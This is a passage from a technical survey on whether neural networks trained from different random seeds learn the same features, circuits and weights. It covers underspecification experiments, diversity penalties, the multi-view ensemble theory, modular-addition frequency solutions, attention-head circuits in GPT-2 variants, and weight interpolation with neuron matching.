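| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted ones. The seed made much less difference when only the brightness changed, so the training data seem to determine some behaviours much more than others.

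These results show that the copies compute different functions, but not which features are responsible. Severe pixelation produces images unlike anything in the training set, and two networks that rely on the same features could still respond to them differently. ObjectNet is a more natural test because its photographs are uncorrupted. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Some of this increase is expected because the networks make many more errors on ObjectNet.

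The language experiment tested one feature, the association between gender and occupation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each network rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. For each of the 100 networks, they calculated how strongly this preference correlated with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although scores on the task itself ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

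Networks fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, especially on the pronoun task, so the pretraining seed had a lasting influence. Every network showed some gender association, but the seed affected how much each one relied on it. A direction that weakens the association in one network might well weaken it in the others by a different amount. Five pretraining runs are a small sample, and at 340 million parameters these models are far smaller than current language models.

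D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random initialisation at fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images from the new camera did not explain this (p = 0.007). A similar comparison of skin-condition classifiers gave less clear results. Accuracy varied between networks within several skin types, but sampling noise could account for most of this variation, and the team described the analysis as exploratory.

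They also analysed mathematically a simple network in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer. Two such networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable error on ordinary data. But a small shift of the inputs, designed to disrupt one network, can roughly triple its error while hardly affecting the other. This shift is a direction in input space, but a weight-space direction might fail to transfer in much the same way. The result may exaggerate the problem for ordinary networks, which can learn new features in their first layer.

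### Forcing networks onto different features

Retraining a network with different random seeds finds only the solutions that training tends to reach. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately searched for others. Their training images were collages of four tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1, a 0 or 1 from a photographed house number, a pullover or a coat, and a car or a truck. In training, all four tiles agreed with the label, so any one of them was enough to predict it. In each of four test sets, only one tile still agreed with the label, and the other three were randomised.

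With ordinary training, all the networks relied on only a few pixels of the handwritten digit, although other features would also have solved the task. They scored 99.8% on the test set where the digit tile was informative and about 50%, or chance, on each of the others.

To find other solutions, Teney and colleagues trained several networks together and added a penalty when two of them were sensitive to the same changes in an image. The input gradient ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of a network's output with respect to each pixel. For each pair of networks f1 and f2 and each training image x, the penalty is

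cos²(∇f1(x), ∇f2(x)) = (∇f1(x)·∇f2(x))² / (‖∇f1(x)‖² ‖∇f2(x)‖²).

The penalty is zero when the gradients are orthogonal and one when they are parallel. In the two-feature problem, where f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the input gradient is (w1, w2). The penalty is therefore zero for the pair of solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ½ for the pair (1, 0) and (½, ½). When the gradients are orthogonal, a small random change to the image also has statistically independent effects on the two outputs.

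This penalty alone worked poorly, because the networks could satisfy it by relying on different individual pixels. Even with 1,024 networks, the best accuracy on each of the three neglected tiles was only 58% to 67%. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in realistic images. They used a generative model to estimate the realistic changes from unlabelled images, then penalised the squared distance between each input gradient and its projection onto those changes.

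With both penalties, eight networks were enough to cover all four tiles. The table shows the accuracy of the best network on each test set. For the third row, the team dropped the penalties and fine-tuned each network on the parts of the images to which it was more sensitive than the other seven were.

| Training method | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
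| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| Both penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained on data like the test set | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Teney and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best network for each tile, so these figures would overstate what someone could achieve without them. The figures are still good evidence that the other solutions exist and that the same architecture can represent them.

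The team also applied the method to classifying microscope images of tissue as tumour or normal, with test images from hospitals that were not in the training data. They took a network that others had trained, froze all of it except the final classifier, and retrained that. With ordinary training, accuracy at the new hospitals was 68.4% and barely changed with the seed. When they trained 12 classifiers with the penalties, the best one, again selected using test labels, reached 81.6%.

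The frozen layers therefore already contained useful information that the ordinary classifier did not use. The models' hidden layers were identical, so comparing only those layers would not show that the classifiers relied on different parts of them. Because of this difference, the same direction in the frozen weights could have different effects on each model's output.

### The multi-view account

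Networks trained from different seeds may learn different features when several features are about equally easy to learn. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) develops a theory of such cases to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. All ten reached about 100% accuracy on the training images, and their test accuracy averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Averaging their outputs raised test accuracy to 76.9%. Combining the ten networks into one large model and training it as a whole gave 68.9%, so extra size did not explain the gain.

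They propose that many classes have several "views", each of which is enough to recognise the class. A car, for example, has wheels, headlights and windows. In their simplest example, there are two classes with two features each. In 80% of the images, both features of the correct class are present, and in the other 20% only one is. Training then proceeds in two stages:

1. The network quickly learns one feature for each class. Which one it learns depends on the random initial weights, with a probability of one half for each. This is enough to classify 90% of the training images: all those with both features and half of those with one.
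2. These images now contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the missing features, so it memorises them using incidental noise.

The network ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. A network trained from another seed reaches the same accuracies but may learn different features. Averaging several networks helps because together they are likely to have learned both features of each class.

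In this example, two networks learn the same feature for a given class half of the time. If the choices for different classes are independent, only about one pair of networks in a thousand will match on all of ten such classes. Suppose network A recognises cars by their wheels and network B by their headlights. A direction that strengthens A's response to wheels has no counterpart in B, and renumbering the neurons cannot create one. Other directions could still transfer, including those for classes where A and B have learned the same feature.

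Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this account for two-layer convolutional networks with a smoothed ReLU. The proof covers synthetic data with many classes, each with two features, and assumes that all the features are orthogonal. With high probability, a network trained by gradient descent reaches zero training error but has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, where μ is a positive number set by the data. The average of enough such networks has a test error of at most 0.01μ. In the example above, μ corresponds to the 20% of images with only one feature, and a single network fails on half of them.

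The proof also covers distillation, in which a new network learns to match the outputs of the averaged networks instead of the original labels. An averaged output might rate an image as mostly car but slightly cat, because the headlights look like a cat's eyes. To reproduce this, the new network has to learn the headlight feature even if it could already identify the car by its wheels. Its error also falls to at most 0.01μ, so a single network can learn all the features, although ordinary training leaves some of them out.

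Experiments on real images support parts of this theory. Heat maps show that ten ResNet-34 networks use different parts of cars to recognise them. When Allen-Zhu and Li distilled the CIFAR-100 ensemble into ten new ResNet-34 networks, averaging the new networks' outputs raised accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 points for the original ten. The distilled networks seem to share more features, though some variety remains. If so, directions should transfer better between distilled networks, but the experiments did not test this.

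Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether the data contain enough redundant information. They trained new networks on the channels of an intermediate layer of a trained network. In one case, giving each new network only an eighth of the channels reduced individual accuracy from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy only from 79.6% to 78.2%. This suggests that much of the information needed for classification is available in more than one place. The theory requires this redundancy, but redundancy doesn't show that networks trained normally from different seeds learn different features. An ensemble's gain in accuracy doesn't show this either, since networks could use the same features and make different errors.

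They argue that the gain does not come from averaging out random errors. On artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions, which lack the multi-view structure, averaging did not improve accuracy, even though individual networks varied more than on CIFAR-100. *Three mysteries in deep learning*, their less technical account published by Microsoft, adds that averaging 100 networks typically does no better than averaging ten, as one would expect if networks trained from different seeds all draw on a limited pool of features.

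### Simplicity and data diversity

In the multi-view theory, the features of a class are equally easy to learn, so the initial weights determine which ones a network learns. In Teney and colleagues' collages, the handwritten digit was much easier to learn than the other tiles, and networks trained in the ordinary way consistently relied on it. This tendency to learn simple solutions when more complex ones fit equally well is called simplicity bias. It makes networks trained from different seeds more likely to share features, which favors transfer.

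Whether a feature is simple depends on the architecture. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) added an artificial fourth channel to small photographs. They divided the photographs' ten classes into two groups and made the group identifiable from the fourth channel too, through the strength of a fixed pattern v hidden in noise. A linear classifier could use this signal, whereas separating the photographs into the two groups required a much more complex function. A fully connected network always relied on the artificial channel, as simplicity bias predicts.

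Two convolutional networks used the artificial channel only when v was a pattern to which their architecture was especially sensitive before training. For other choices of v, they ignored this simple signal and used only the photographs, although this lowered their test accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues averaged the initial sensitivity over random initial weights, so it is a property of the architecture rather than of a particular seed. It could therefore lead independently trained networks with the same architecture to use the same feature, and networks with another architecture to use a different one. The published results average over only three seeds, too few to show how often individual seeds deviate from this behavior.

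More varied data can also narrow the choice. In the two-feature problem, the data require only that w1 + w2 = 1. Adding one example with inputs (1, 0) and target 1 forces w1 to be 1, so the only solution is (1, 0). Teney and colleagues argue more generally that networks can learn from data which features will remain reliable elsewhere, but only if the data are suitably varied, for example by including examples from several environments or pairs of examples that differ in one relevant respect.

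A few such examples may not be enough for a large network. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, 20% of the images contain only one feature of the correct class, so learning both features would help the network fit the training data. The network still learns only one, because it can memorise the exceptions. A linear model with two weights lacks the capacity to do this. Adding varied data is therefore more likely to determine which feature the network learns when the network cannot easily memorise the new examples, or when there are enough of them to keep influencing the gradient.

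### Harder tasks and recurrent networks

A demanding task can also restrict the available solutions. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds for each condition. The networks learned to remember binary values, compare two signals separated by a delay, generate sine waves, or track a position from speed and direction. The team made the tasks harder by adding more input and output channels, and made the comparison task harder in other ways too, such as by lengthening the delay. They trained all networks on a task to a similar loss before comparing them at three levels:

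- For behaviour, they tested each network on longer sequences than in training, usually twice as long, and measured how much the loss varied across networks.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule A that predicts how a network's hidden activity changes from one step to the next. The distance between two networks is the smallest value of ‖A1 − C·A2·C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C.
- For weights, they compared the recurrent weight matrices W1 and W2 after finding the best reordering of neurons. The distance is the smallest value of ‖W1 − Pᵀ·W2·P‖ over all permutations P.

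As the tasks became harder, the networks became more alike in their dynamics and behaviour but less alike in their weights. Huang and colleagues also varied three properties of the networks and their training. The table shows how each change affected the differences between seeds.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
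| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Huang and colleagues explain the divergence in weights by how far training has to move them. On an easy task, the random features present at initialisation may be nearly sufficient, so the weights change little. On a harder task, the network has to build new features, so the weights move further from their different starting points. The team measured this movement and found that it was larger on harder tasks. They then used a scaling factor in the network to vary the strength of feature learning, and found the same pattern in dynamics and weights. This supports their explanation, but doesn't prove that feature learning accounts for the whole effect of task difficulty. They also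 suggest that solutions to harder tasks may lie further apart in weight space.

The distance between weights is an uncertain measure of how much the underlying mechanisms differ. Doubling every entry in both matrices doubles the distance between them, so the distance can grow just because training produces larger weights. The networks also use tanh, so two that differ only by sign flips are equivalent, but they can appear far apart because the search for P doesn't include these flips. The comparison of dynamics allows any rotation, which makes a match easier to find.

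Even so, the experiment shows that similar behavior is weak evidence of similar weights, even after the neurons have been reordered. A description of one network's dynamics might hold for all 50, while an edit to its weights works only in that network. The experiment did not transfer any edits, so how often this happens is unknown. It also didn't examine tasks with several qualitatively different solutions, such as modular addition, where making the task harder might have other effects.

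With stronger feature learning, the networks' dynamics became more alike, but their behaviour on longer sequences became more varied. Huang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfit the training sequences. Networks can therefore have very similar dynamics and behaviour on the training task and still respond differently to new inputs.

### Evidence that seeds follow similar paths

Independently trained networks also have a lot in common. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, two ResNet-50 copies with 75.9% accuracy gave different answers on only 16% of the ordinary ImageNet images. If their errors had been independent, exactly one copy would have been right on about 37% of the images, so they must share many errors. Some images may be difficult for any classifier, whatever features it uses, but one would still expect this agreement if the copies relied largely on the same features.

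Networks also resemble each other throughout training. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, optimisation method, seed and other settings. They saved each network at about 70 points during training and recorded the probability it assigned to each class for each of the 50,000 training images. This gave about 150,000 sets of predictions, each a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

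These points lay close to a surface with very few dimensions. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between them, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. Architecture visibly affected a network's path, but the optimisation method and regularisation had little effect. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but faster. Even networks first trained on random labels soon joined the common path once they were given the correct labels.

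Mao and colleagues suggest that the shape of this path may reflect networks learning easy images early and confusing ones late. If so, networks trained from different seeds learn the images in a similar order, and the simplest explanation would be that they learn similar features in a similar order. This would favour transfer, at least for features that networks learn early and that most images contain.

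However, predictions on the training images can't confirm this explanation. In the two-feature problem, suppose one network starts at (0.5, −0.5) and another at (−0.5, 0.5). Both start with w1 + w2 = 0, and their sums stay equal during training, so their training predictions are identical at every step. But gradient descent leaves w1 − w2 unchanged, so the first network ends at (1, 0), relying only on x1, and the second at (0, 1), relying only on x2. Their outputs on the input (1, 0) differ by 1 throughout training.

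## Tasks with one right answer and several internal solutions

In some tasks, a rule fixes the answer for every possible input, so any two correct networks give the same answers. The seed can then affect only how a network reaches the answer and how it scores the alternatives. Much of the research on such differences uses modular addition. A network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and has to return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 11, for example, 7 and 9 add up to 16, so the answer is 5. There are only p² pairs, so researchers can test a trained network on all of them.

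### Adding numbers with waves

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights that solve the task in a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron has a frequency k, which is the number of times a wave repeats as the input runs through the p possible values. The calculation has four steps:

1. The neuron's weight for input a is cos(2πka/p + φ), and its weight for input b is cos(2πkb/p + ψ), where φ and ψ are random shifts called phases. The neuron adds these two numbers.
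2. Squaring the result produces several terms. One of them is cos(2πk(a+b)/p + φ + ψ), a wave in the sum a + b.
3. The weight from the neuron to a candidate answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ). Multiplying the two waves gives ½·cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), plus terms that still contain the phases.
4. Across many neurons with different phases, the terms containing phases cancel.

Apart from a constant factor, the score for candidate c is therefore the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over the network's frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. If p is prime, every cosine is below 1 at all other candidates, so the right answer has the highest score. Gromov found that gradient descent arrives at very similar weights.

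Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so p = 11 has five distinct frequencies, 1 to 5. The table shows how different sets of frequencies score the right answer and candidates that miss it by 1 to 5 in either direction.

| Frequencies | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Off by 4 | Off by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.26 | −0.24 | −1.10 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | −0.80 | −1.10 | 1.26 | −0.12 | −0.24 |
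| 4 and 5 | 2 | −1.61 | 0.70 | 0.19 | −0.54 | 0.27 |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

All four sets solve the task, even though the first shares no frequencies with the second or third. Networks whose neurons don't square their inputs can also solve it with different sets of frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a ReLU network with random phases, any choice of nonzero frequencies gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the network gets wider.

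A wave such as cos(2πka/p) is a property of the input, so networks with different frequencies rely on different input features. In these networks, unlike those in the previous section, the difference never shows up as a wrong answer.

### Why relabelling does not help

Reordering the hidden neurons moves each neuron together with its weights, so the network keeps the same frequencies. Rescaling a neuron changes the height of its waves but not how often they repeat. In a transformer, the waves are in the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the inputs. Rotating the residual stream rotates all these vectors together without changing how much of each frequency they contain. All these symmetries also preserve a network's scores, but the scores in the table differ from row to row.

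Suppose network A uses frequencies 1 and 2, and network B uses 4 and 5. A direction t increases the output weights of A's frequency-1 neurons by 10%, which increases A's confidence in the right answer. To apply t to B, we pair these neurons with B's frequency-4 neurons, matching their phases, and add the same numbers to B's output weights. The added weights form a wave of frequency 1 in c, but the neurons' activations form a wave of frequency 4 in a + b. The product peaks at c = 4(a + b). When a + b is 5, the step therefore pushes B towards the wrong answer 9, because 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11.

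Renumbering the inputs and outputs can sometimes match the frequencies. For example, multiplying every number by 4 and taking the remainder after division by 11 preserves sums, because 4(a+b) = 4a + 4b. A wave of frequency 1 in 4a is a wave of frequency 4 in a, and frequency 2 becomes 8, which is equivalent to 3. This renumbering therefore turns the set {1, 2} into {3, 4}, and the first row of the table into the second.

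Following Gromov's formulas for more general modular tasks, one can make this change in the weights by replacing a, b and c with 4a, 4b and 4c. This shuffles the weights among input and output labels, whereas a parameter symmetry leaves each label's weights in place. The new network gives the pair (10, 5) the scores that the old one gave to (7, 9), with the candidate answers renumbered too. A direction carried over in this way has a matching effect only if the test inputs are also changed. For example, if it lowered the first network's confidence on 7 + 9, it would lower the second's on 10 + 5.

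Most sets of frequencies cannot be matched even by renumbering. For example, no multiplier turns {1, 2} into {4, 5}, as the different scores in the third row show. For p = 59 there are 29 frequencies and 23,751 possible sets of four, and renumbering connects each set to only 28 others, so two randomly chosen sets would match about once in 800 attempts.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of renumbering to convert each neuron's frequency to 1, and find that neurons from different architectures then look alike. But each frequency needs its own renumbering, so this doesn't provide one set of coordinates for comparing whole networks.

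### When networks learn every frequency

In theory, the initial weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised version of training for a network with one hidden layer and squared activations. The frequency that starts strongest in a neuron suppresses the others exponentially fast. With random initial weights, each frequency is equally likely to dominate.

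In a wide network, these random frequencies should include every possible one. If each neuron's frequency is independently random among the 29 available for p = 59, a layer of 100 neurons will miss about one frequency on average. With 232 neurons, the chance of missing any is below 1%.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, arrived at the same width by a different method. They studied the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one, on the pair where this gap is smallest. They proved that if a network of this kind has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons (232 for p = 59), every solution with the largest possible margin for its total weight size uses all the frequencies, with one frequency per neuron. Using every frequency probably helps because all wrong candidates then receive the same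 low score, as in the last row of the table.

The theorem describes an ideal solution for a network that has seen every pair, and training with weak regularisation should approach that solution. Experiments support this. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the condition to sums of more than two numbers. They trained a network to add four numbers modulo 47, using the 2,944 neurons their formula requires, and found all the frequencies in nearly equal shares. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that 512 ReLU neurons covered all 11 frequencies for p = 23, with phases spread evenly within each frequency.

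Two such networks use the same features, and nearly every neuron in one should have a close match in the other. Reordering the neurons should then be enough to transfer a direction, as in the very wide networks discussed earlier.

The guarantee covers only networks with one hidden layer that receive each input number directly. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number of frequencies. They note that earlier studies of networks with trainable embeddings found only three to seven. They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. By their formula, if the frequencies in a network of this kind are chosen at random, five give a reasonable margin with 90% probability for a modulus of 59, and eleven do for a modulus of 59,000. Learning every frequency is therefore largely unnecessary, and networks trained from different seeds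 can learn different sets.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each for p = 31, where Morwani's condition would require only 120 neurons. They ranked the 15 frequencies by strength in the first layer and removed all but a few. Test accuracy was 86% when they kept the six strongest and 40% when they kept six chosen at random. These networks depend mainly on some of the frequencies, although they are wide enough to use them all.

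The modulus can also narrow the range of frequencies that networks are likely to learn. When McCracken and colleagues used a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66.

### Clocks, pizzas and one abstract algorithm

Networks with the same frequencies might still combine them differently. In 2023 Zhong and co-workers described two variants, the "clock" and the "pizza", which McCracken and colleagues summarise. Both place each input on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p. A clock network adds the two angles. A pizza network averages the two points, which gives a point whose direction depends on a + b but whose distance from the centre depends on a − b. In the pizza variant, each frequency therefore contributes

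|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

to the score. With p = 11 and inputs 5 apart, the first factor is 0.14 for frequency 1 and 0.96 for frequency 2. Removing frequency 2 from a clock network that uses both would leave the right answer ahead of its nearest rival by 0.16. In a pizza network, the lead on these inputs would be only 0.02. An edit could therefore have quite different consequences in the two networks even if their frequencies were identical.

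Zhong and co-workers found that changing the architecture and training settings could produce either variant, and that one network could contain both. This appeared to contradict even weak universality, which requires only that networks share algorithms.

McCracken and colleagues disagree, arguing that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller ones. In the p = 11 example, the frequency-4 neurons give high scores to the right answer and to candidates 3 away from it. The frequency-5 neurons give high scores to the right answer and to candidates 2 away. Only the right answer scores highly with both groups, so the network identifies it by combining their scores.

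McCracken and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, across many seeds and settings. In a large share of these networks, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy. This is strong evidence for a shared family of solutions, but the family includes any random choice of frequencies and any way of combining them. They compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, which produces quite different machine code. An edit to one program's machine code would not normally work in another.

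Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that true clocks don't arise in practice. They examined the inputs to first-layer neurons, one frequency at a time, in networks including a "clock" and a "pizza" published by Zhong and co-workers. In both, the inputs formed the disc produced by adding points on a circle, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side, the inputs formed a torus, which needs four dimensions and keeps the two angles separate. The theorem behind this comparison covers only the first layer, so a matching disc is weaker evidence about how later layers process it.

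The networks Sager and colleagues trained also receive their inputs side by side. Their scores hardly depended on a − b, which rules out the pizza variant in every seed and for every training method that solved the task. This fits the view that the architecture, more than the seed, determines how a network combines the waves.

Solutions other than waves also exist. Morwani and colleagues construct weights that fit every pair without using a small set of frequencies, but these weights have a lower margin, so training doesn't reach them. The task alone therefore doesn't explain why networks agree on this family of algorithms, because training also has to favour it.

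### Beyond addition

Modular addition is the simplest case of group composition, in which a network learns to combine two elements of a mathematical group. In another case, the network predicts the result of applying two reorderings of five objects in turn. For groups in general, irreducible representations, which describe group elements as matrices, play the role that frequencies play in modular addition. He and colleagues prove that, in their idealised model of training, each neuron converges to one representation with probability 1. Chughtai and colleagues (2023), cited by Sager and colleagues, found that the representations a network learns, and the order in which it learns them, vary between runs.

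Researchers have also disagreed about the algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai and co-workers proposed that networks multiply these matrices for every group. Stander and co-workers then examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions. They found circuits based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a group divides into, and rejected the claim that networks use matrix multiplication for every group. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets unify these cases too, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander's results for reorderings, so most kinds of group remain untested.

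### Circuits in recurrent networks and GPT-2

In these arithmetic tasks, researchers know which internal quantities to look for. *Same behavior, different mechanism* uses a test that needs less prior knowledge and counts the components that carry the answer. In the 30 recurrent networks described earlier, which track whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, two to four hidden units carried the answer, depending on the network. Each network had only six hidden units, so the experimenters could test every possible set.

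These counts depend on a threshold, because a set was considered sufficient if the activation-copying test described earlier succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two almost identical networks can have different counts if their success rates fall on either side of 90%. In one network, the count fell from four to three between two saved checkpoints of the same training run, with almost no change in accuracy. A difference in circuit size between seeds may therefore reflect a small difference in how strongly the same units carry the answer.

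The experimenters applied a similar test to language models. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They took a second prompt that repeated Mary's name instead of John's, copied the outputs of selected attention heads at its last word into the model's run on the first prompt, and checked whether the answer switched to "John". They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five Stanford models of the same architecture. The Stanford models differ from one another only in their seed, but OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, so its differences from them could have other causes. The table shows how often the best single head and the best pair of heads switched the answer.

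| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Smallest set above 90% (layer.head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 8.7, 9.0 |

All six models chose the right name in at least 98.9% of prompts. In each Stanford model, exactly one pair of heads passed the test. One head was always in layer 8, and the other was in layer 10 in four models and layer 9 in the fifth. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so the five seeds agree much more closely than they appear to from the head numbers. Raising the threshold to 95% increases the count to three heads for seeds 49 and 343 and leaves it at two for the others. The count in one Stanford model also rose from two to three and returned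 to two during the second half of training.

For four of the Stanford models, reordering the heads could bring the important ones into the same positions. Reordering can't move heads between layers, so it couldn't do this for seed 777 or for GPT-2 small, whose three important heads are all in layers 7 and 8. Even heads in matching positions may store their information in different coordinates or contribute to the answer in different ways. The test measures whether a set of heads carries the answer and doesn't compare what the heads compute.

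### The level at which networks agree

Independently trained networks are most alike in the family of algorithms they use. Sager and colleagues fitted the standard wave formula to their networks' scores, and the fitted formula alone answered every held-out pair correctly in every seed they checked. But it explained only 57% of the variation in the scores of their ordinary networks. Scores from different seeds had a correlation of 0.446, even though the networks were trained on the same examples and were almost perfectly accurate. Someone who understood one of these networks could predict the form of another network's calculation much better than that network's confidence in particular wrong answers.

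Whether independently trained networks learn the same features depends on their architecture. Wide networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies, while deeper networks and those with trainable embeddings use only some of them. The networks' weights agree even less than their features, because networks with the same frequencies can have different phases and distribute the frequencies differently among their neurons. Reordering the neurons can correct much of this mismatch only when each network has enough neurons for close matches to exist.

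Knowing the algorithm allows a looser kind of transfer. If a direction strengthens A's most important frequency, a researcher can find B's and build a new direction that strengthens it. Steps along the two directions can raise the right answer's score by the same amount on every pair, while changing the wrong answers' scores differently. The researcher must know that the networks calculate with waves and must measure B's frequencies, because the numbers in A's direction are of no use in B.

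## Straight-line interpolation between independently trained networks

A researcher who knows that two networks both use waves to add numbers can construct matching directions by hand. Most networks aren't understood this well, so transferring directions between them depends on an algorithm that estimates how their weights correspond in general. Researchers usually test this correspondence by using it to align the networks, averaging their weights, and measuring how well the averaged network performs.

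### Measuring a loss barrier

The loss barrier defined earlier is the largest gap between the actual loss and the interpolated loss of the endpoints along the straight line between two networks' weights, θA and θB. To measure it, researchers evaluate networks with weights (1−λ)θA + λθB on the same test data, without further training, typically for λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The gap usually peaks near the midpoint.

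The two networks from the discussion of reordering, whose hidden neurons are swapped, show how a barrier arises. Both return ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2). Halfway between them every weight is ½, so both hidden neurons and both outputs equal ReLU((x1 + x2)/2). Given the input (2, 0), each original network returns (2, 0), but the network with averaged weights returns (1, 1), so the squared error rises from 0 to 2. Reordering B's hidden neurons before averaging makes the two networks' weights identical and removes the barrier.

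Papers calculate the barrier differently, so published values are not always comparable. Some papers, including *Git Re-Basin*, subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses instead of a value interpolated between them. The two definitions agree when the endpoints have equal losses. If the endpoint losses are 1 and 2 and the loss rises linearly along the path, subtracting the interpolated value gives a barrier of 0, while subtracting the average gives 0.5. Other papers report an error barrier, calculated from the share of wrong answers instead of the loss.

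### Branching from one run or aligning two

Two trained networks can have a low barrier between them because they share part of their training. In 2020 Frankle and co-workers trained a parent network for a while, copied it, and trained the copies further with different data orders. According to a summary by Sharma and colleagues, copies made late enough had no barrier between them at the end of training. Late enough meant about 3% of the way through training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and about 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Copies made earlier ended up with large barriers, except in very small networks. Starting from the same random weights is therefore not enough to avoid a barrier without a fairly short period of shared training.

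Branched networks inherit the order of their neurons from the parent, so a low barrier between them is little evidence about independently trained networks, for which the order has to be recovered. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that permuting one network's neurons would usually remove the barrier between independently trained networks. Their early evidence was indirect. They shuffled the neurons of a single trained network and found that the barriers between its shuffled copies resembled those between separate runs, as would be expected if separate runs differed mainly in neuron order. Confirming the conjecture required finding the permutations, and a year later *Git Re-Basin* supplied algorithms that could do so quickly.

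### Matching neurons by their activations

Activation matching pairs neurons that respond to the same inputs. It runs both networks on the same n examples and records each neuron's outputs as a list of n numbers. The score for pairing a neuron in A with one in B is the dot product of their lists. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score is a linear assignment problem, which standard methods solve exactly and quickly.

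In the following example, each network has two neurons in the layer, and the lists give their outputs on three images.

| | B's neuron 1: (3, 1, 0) | B's neuron 2: (0, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
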